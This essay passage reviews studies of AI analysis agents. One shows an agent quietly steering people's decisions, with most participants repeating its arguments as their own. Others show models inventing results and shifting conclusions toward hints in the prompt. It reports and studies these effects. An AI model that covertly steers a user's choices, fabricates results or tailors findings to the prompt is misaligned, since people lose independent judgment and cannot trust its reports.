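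Forming a view first did little to protect participants from the agent's influence. Those who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch if the agent disagreed with them than if it agreed. Afterwards, more than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When explaining their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

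Both options were defensible, so following the agent was not in itself an error, and the participants may have found its arguments good. They also had no experience of the fictional cooperative to weigh against its arguments. By contrast, Allegheny's screeners, who caught many faulty scores, had heard the call and could open the file. KIberblick reports that the researchers registered their analysis plan after 17 participants had begun, but this is a minor weakness because the main effect is so large and coin flips decided the agent's preferences.

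The agent also seems to have prevented mistakes. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report, 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it, and the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. If the two groups were comparable, analysts who refused the agent's help in order to keep their judgment independent would tend to work more slowly and make more serious mistakes.

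The influence would matter most if many teams used the same agent. If ten analysts each choose a productivity measure for their own reasons, they will probably disagree, and the board will see that the answer depends on the measure. But if they all accept one agent's preference, they may agree, and the board will take their agreement as strong evidence. IT之家 reports that the researchers recommend having agents either present the best case for both options or ask for the user's view first. Asking first looks weak by itself, given the result for participants who had already taken a side.

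### Agents that disagree with each other

Specifying what to estimate does not determine the conclusion either. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) gave language models a data set, a hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate, and left the rest of the analysis to them. One task came from an earlier study in which 29 human teams examined whether football referees gave more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found significant evidence that they did, and nine did not.

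The researchers ran 4,946 analyses on three data sets, using two Claude and two Qwen models from 2025. One of the four, Claude Sonnet 4.5, also audited every run under separate instructions and rejected a third of them, some for inventing results. Results still varied among the remaining 3,303. On a question about television news and political opinions, valid analyses even found effects in opposite directions, depending on choices such as which variables to adjust for and whether to combine survey years.

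The wording of the request also shifted the results. Some requests called the hypothesis implausible, and others openly encouraged the model to search for a specification that supported it. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between these two extremes, depending on the data set. Just calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible made a modest difference.

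A more recent experiment found a much larger effect from a mild hint. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), three commercial agents analysed 160 simulated samples to judge whether financial returns were predictable. The researchers either added one sentence about earlier research or added nothing. The table gives the share of analyses that found returns predictable.

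| Agent | Told that earlier research was discouraging | Told nothing | Told that earlier research was encouraging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus | 32% | 46% | 61% |
| Sol | 19% | 38% | 59% |
| Terra | 34% | 68% | 87% |

An analyst may reasonably give earlier research some weight as evidence, but a manager could count it twice. If a manager mentions a promising study and the agent then reaches a favourable conclusion, the manager may think that new data have confirmed the study, when the conclusion partly repeats what the manager typed. The encouraging sentence also produced more favourable conclusions for samples in which returns were not predictable at all.

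When analyses take little effort to run, it is easy to run several and choose a convenient one. If 30% of valid analyses support a hypothesis, someone who runs ten independent ones has a 97% chance of getting at least one that does (1 − 0.7¹⁰). Publishing all ten would show readers how much the results depend on the analyst's choices. Bertran and colleagues recommend reporting the full range of results along with the prompts. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) found differences even between runs with identical settings, and it advises repeating each analysis many times with models from at least two companies.

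Repeating an analysis won't reveal a mistake that every run makes. Without guidance, GPT-6 Astra and Sonnet 5.5 missed the intended child-welfare target in all 60 attempts, and the consistency of their answers might have reassured an analyst. A checklist can't cover every choice either. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) notes that about a third of the 1,120 analytical choices recovered in Bertran and colleagues' study were missing from the researchers' own list, and that one such choice could change a conclusion.

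### How far risk analysis can be automated

Collier, Gruss and Abrahams tested ChatGPT on failure mode and effects analysis and suggested that a language model could draft a list of failures for experts to correct. This approach depends on the experts' review being independent.

In the journal *Risk Analysis*, Stødle and colleagues argued that AI could do more of the work of risk analysis than analysts usually give it, but not all of it. They were concerned that AI methods represent uncertainty poorly. They also held that a risk assessment should inform a decision without dictating it, because the people responsible must weigh things the assessment leaves out.

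The concern about uncertainty depends on how good the tools are, and the 2026 results weaken it. When the models were given a plain description of the setting, the share of child-welfare responses with suitable code rose from 51% for the August models to 100% for the September models. Even when told only which records to use, Opus 5.5 named an assumption in 29 of 30 child-welfare responses. It would be unwise to base a permanent limit on what the other models still leave out.

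The argument about decisions holds however capable the models are. A cooperative's members must decide whether it should care more about its land or its money, and a better model cannot find the answer in farm records. But Herdagdelen and colleagues' trial shows that when a person makes the final choice, it may not reflect their priorities. An organisation could officially keep an expert in charge while the agent's preferences determine most of the analysis.

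Expertise may still help people notice when an analysis is wrong. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma et al., 2026) describes 20 professionals who did the same data-science test with the same agent. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to submit invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and checked the agent's output, and finished less as a result. An employer who counts completed tasks would reward the people who delegated more, even though their solutions were more likely to be invalid.

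Zhang and Coston recommend that analysts write down the target, the past decision that may have affected it, and the records to learn from before they ask for code. They should then check which column the code predicts, which records it uses and how it weights them. Nobody has yet tested whether this improves real work. In the invented city with the visiting nurse, such a request could account for the effect of earlier visits, but not for the injuries missing from the ambulance records unless someone at the city knew about them and found another source of data.
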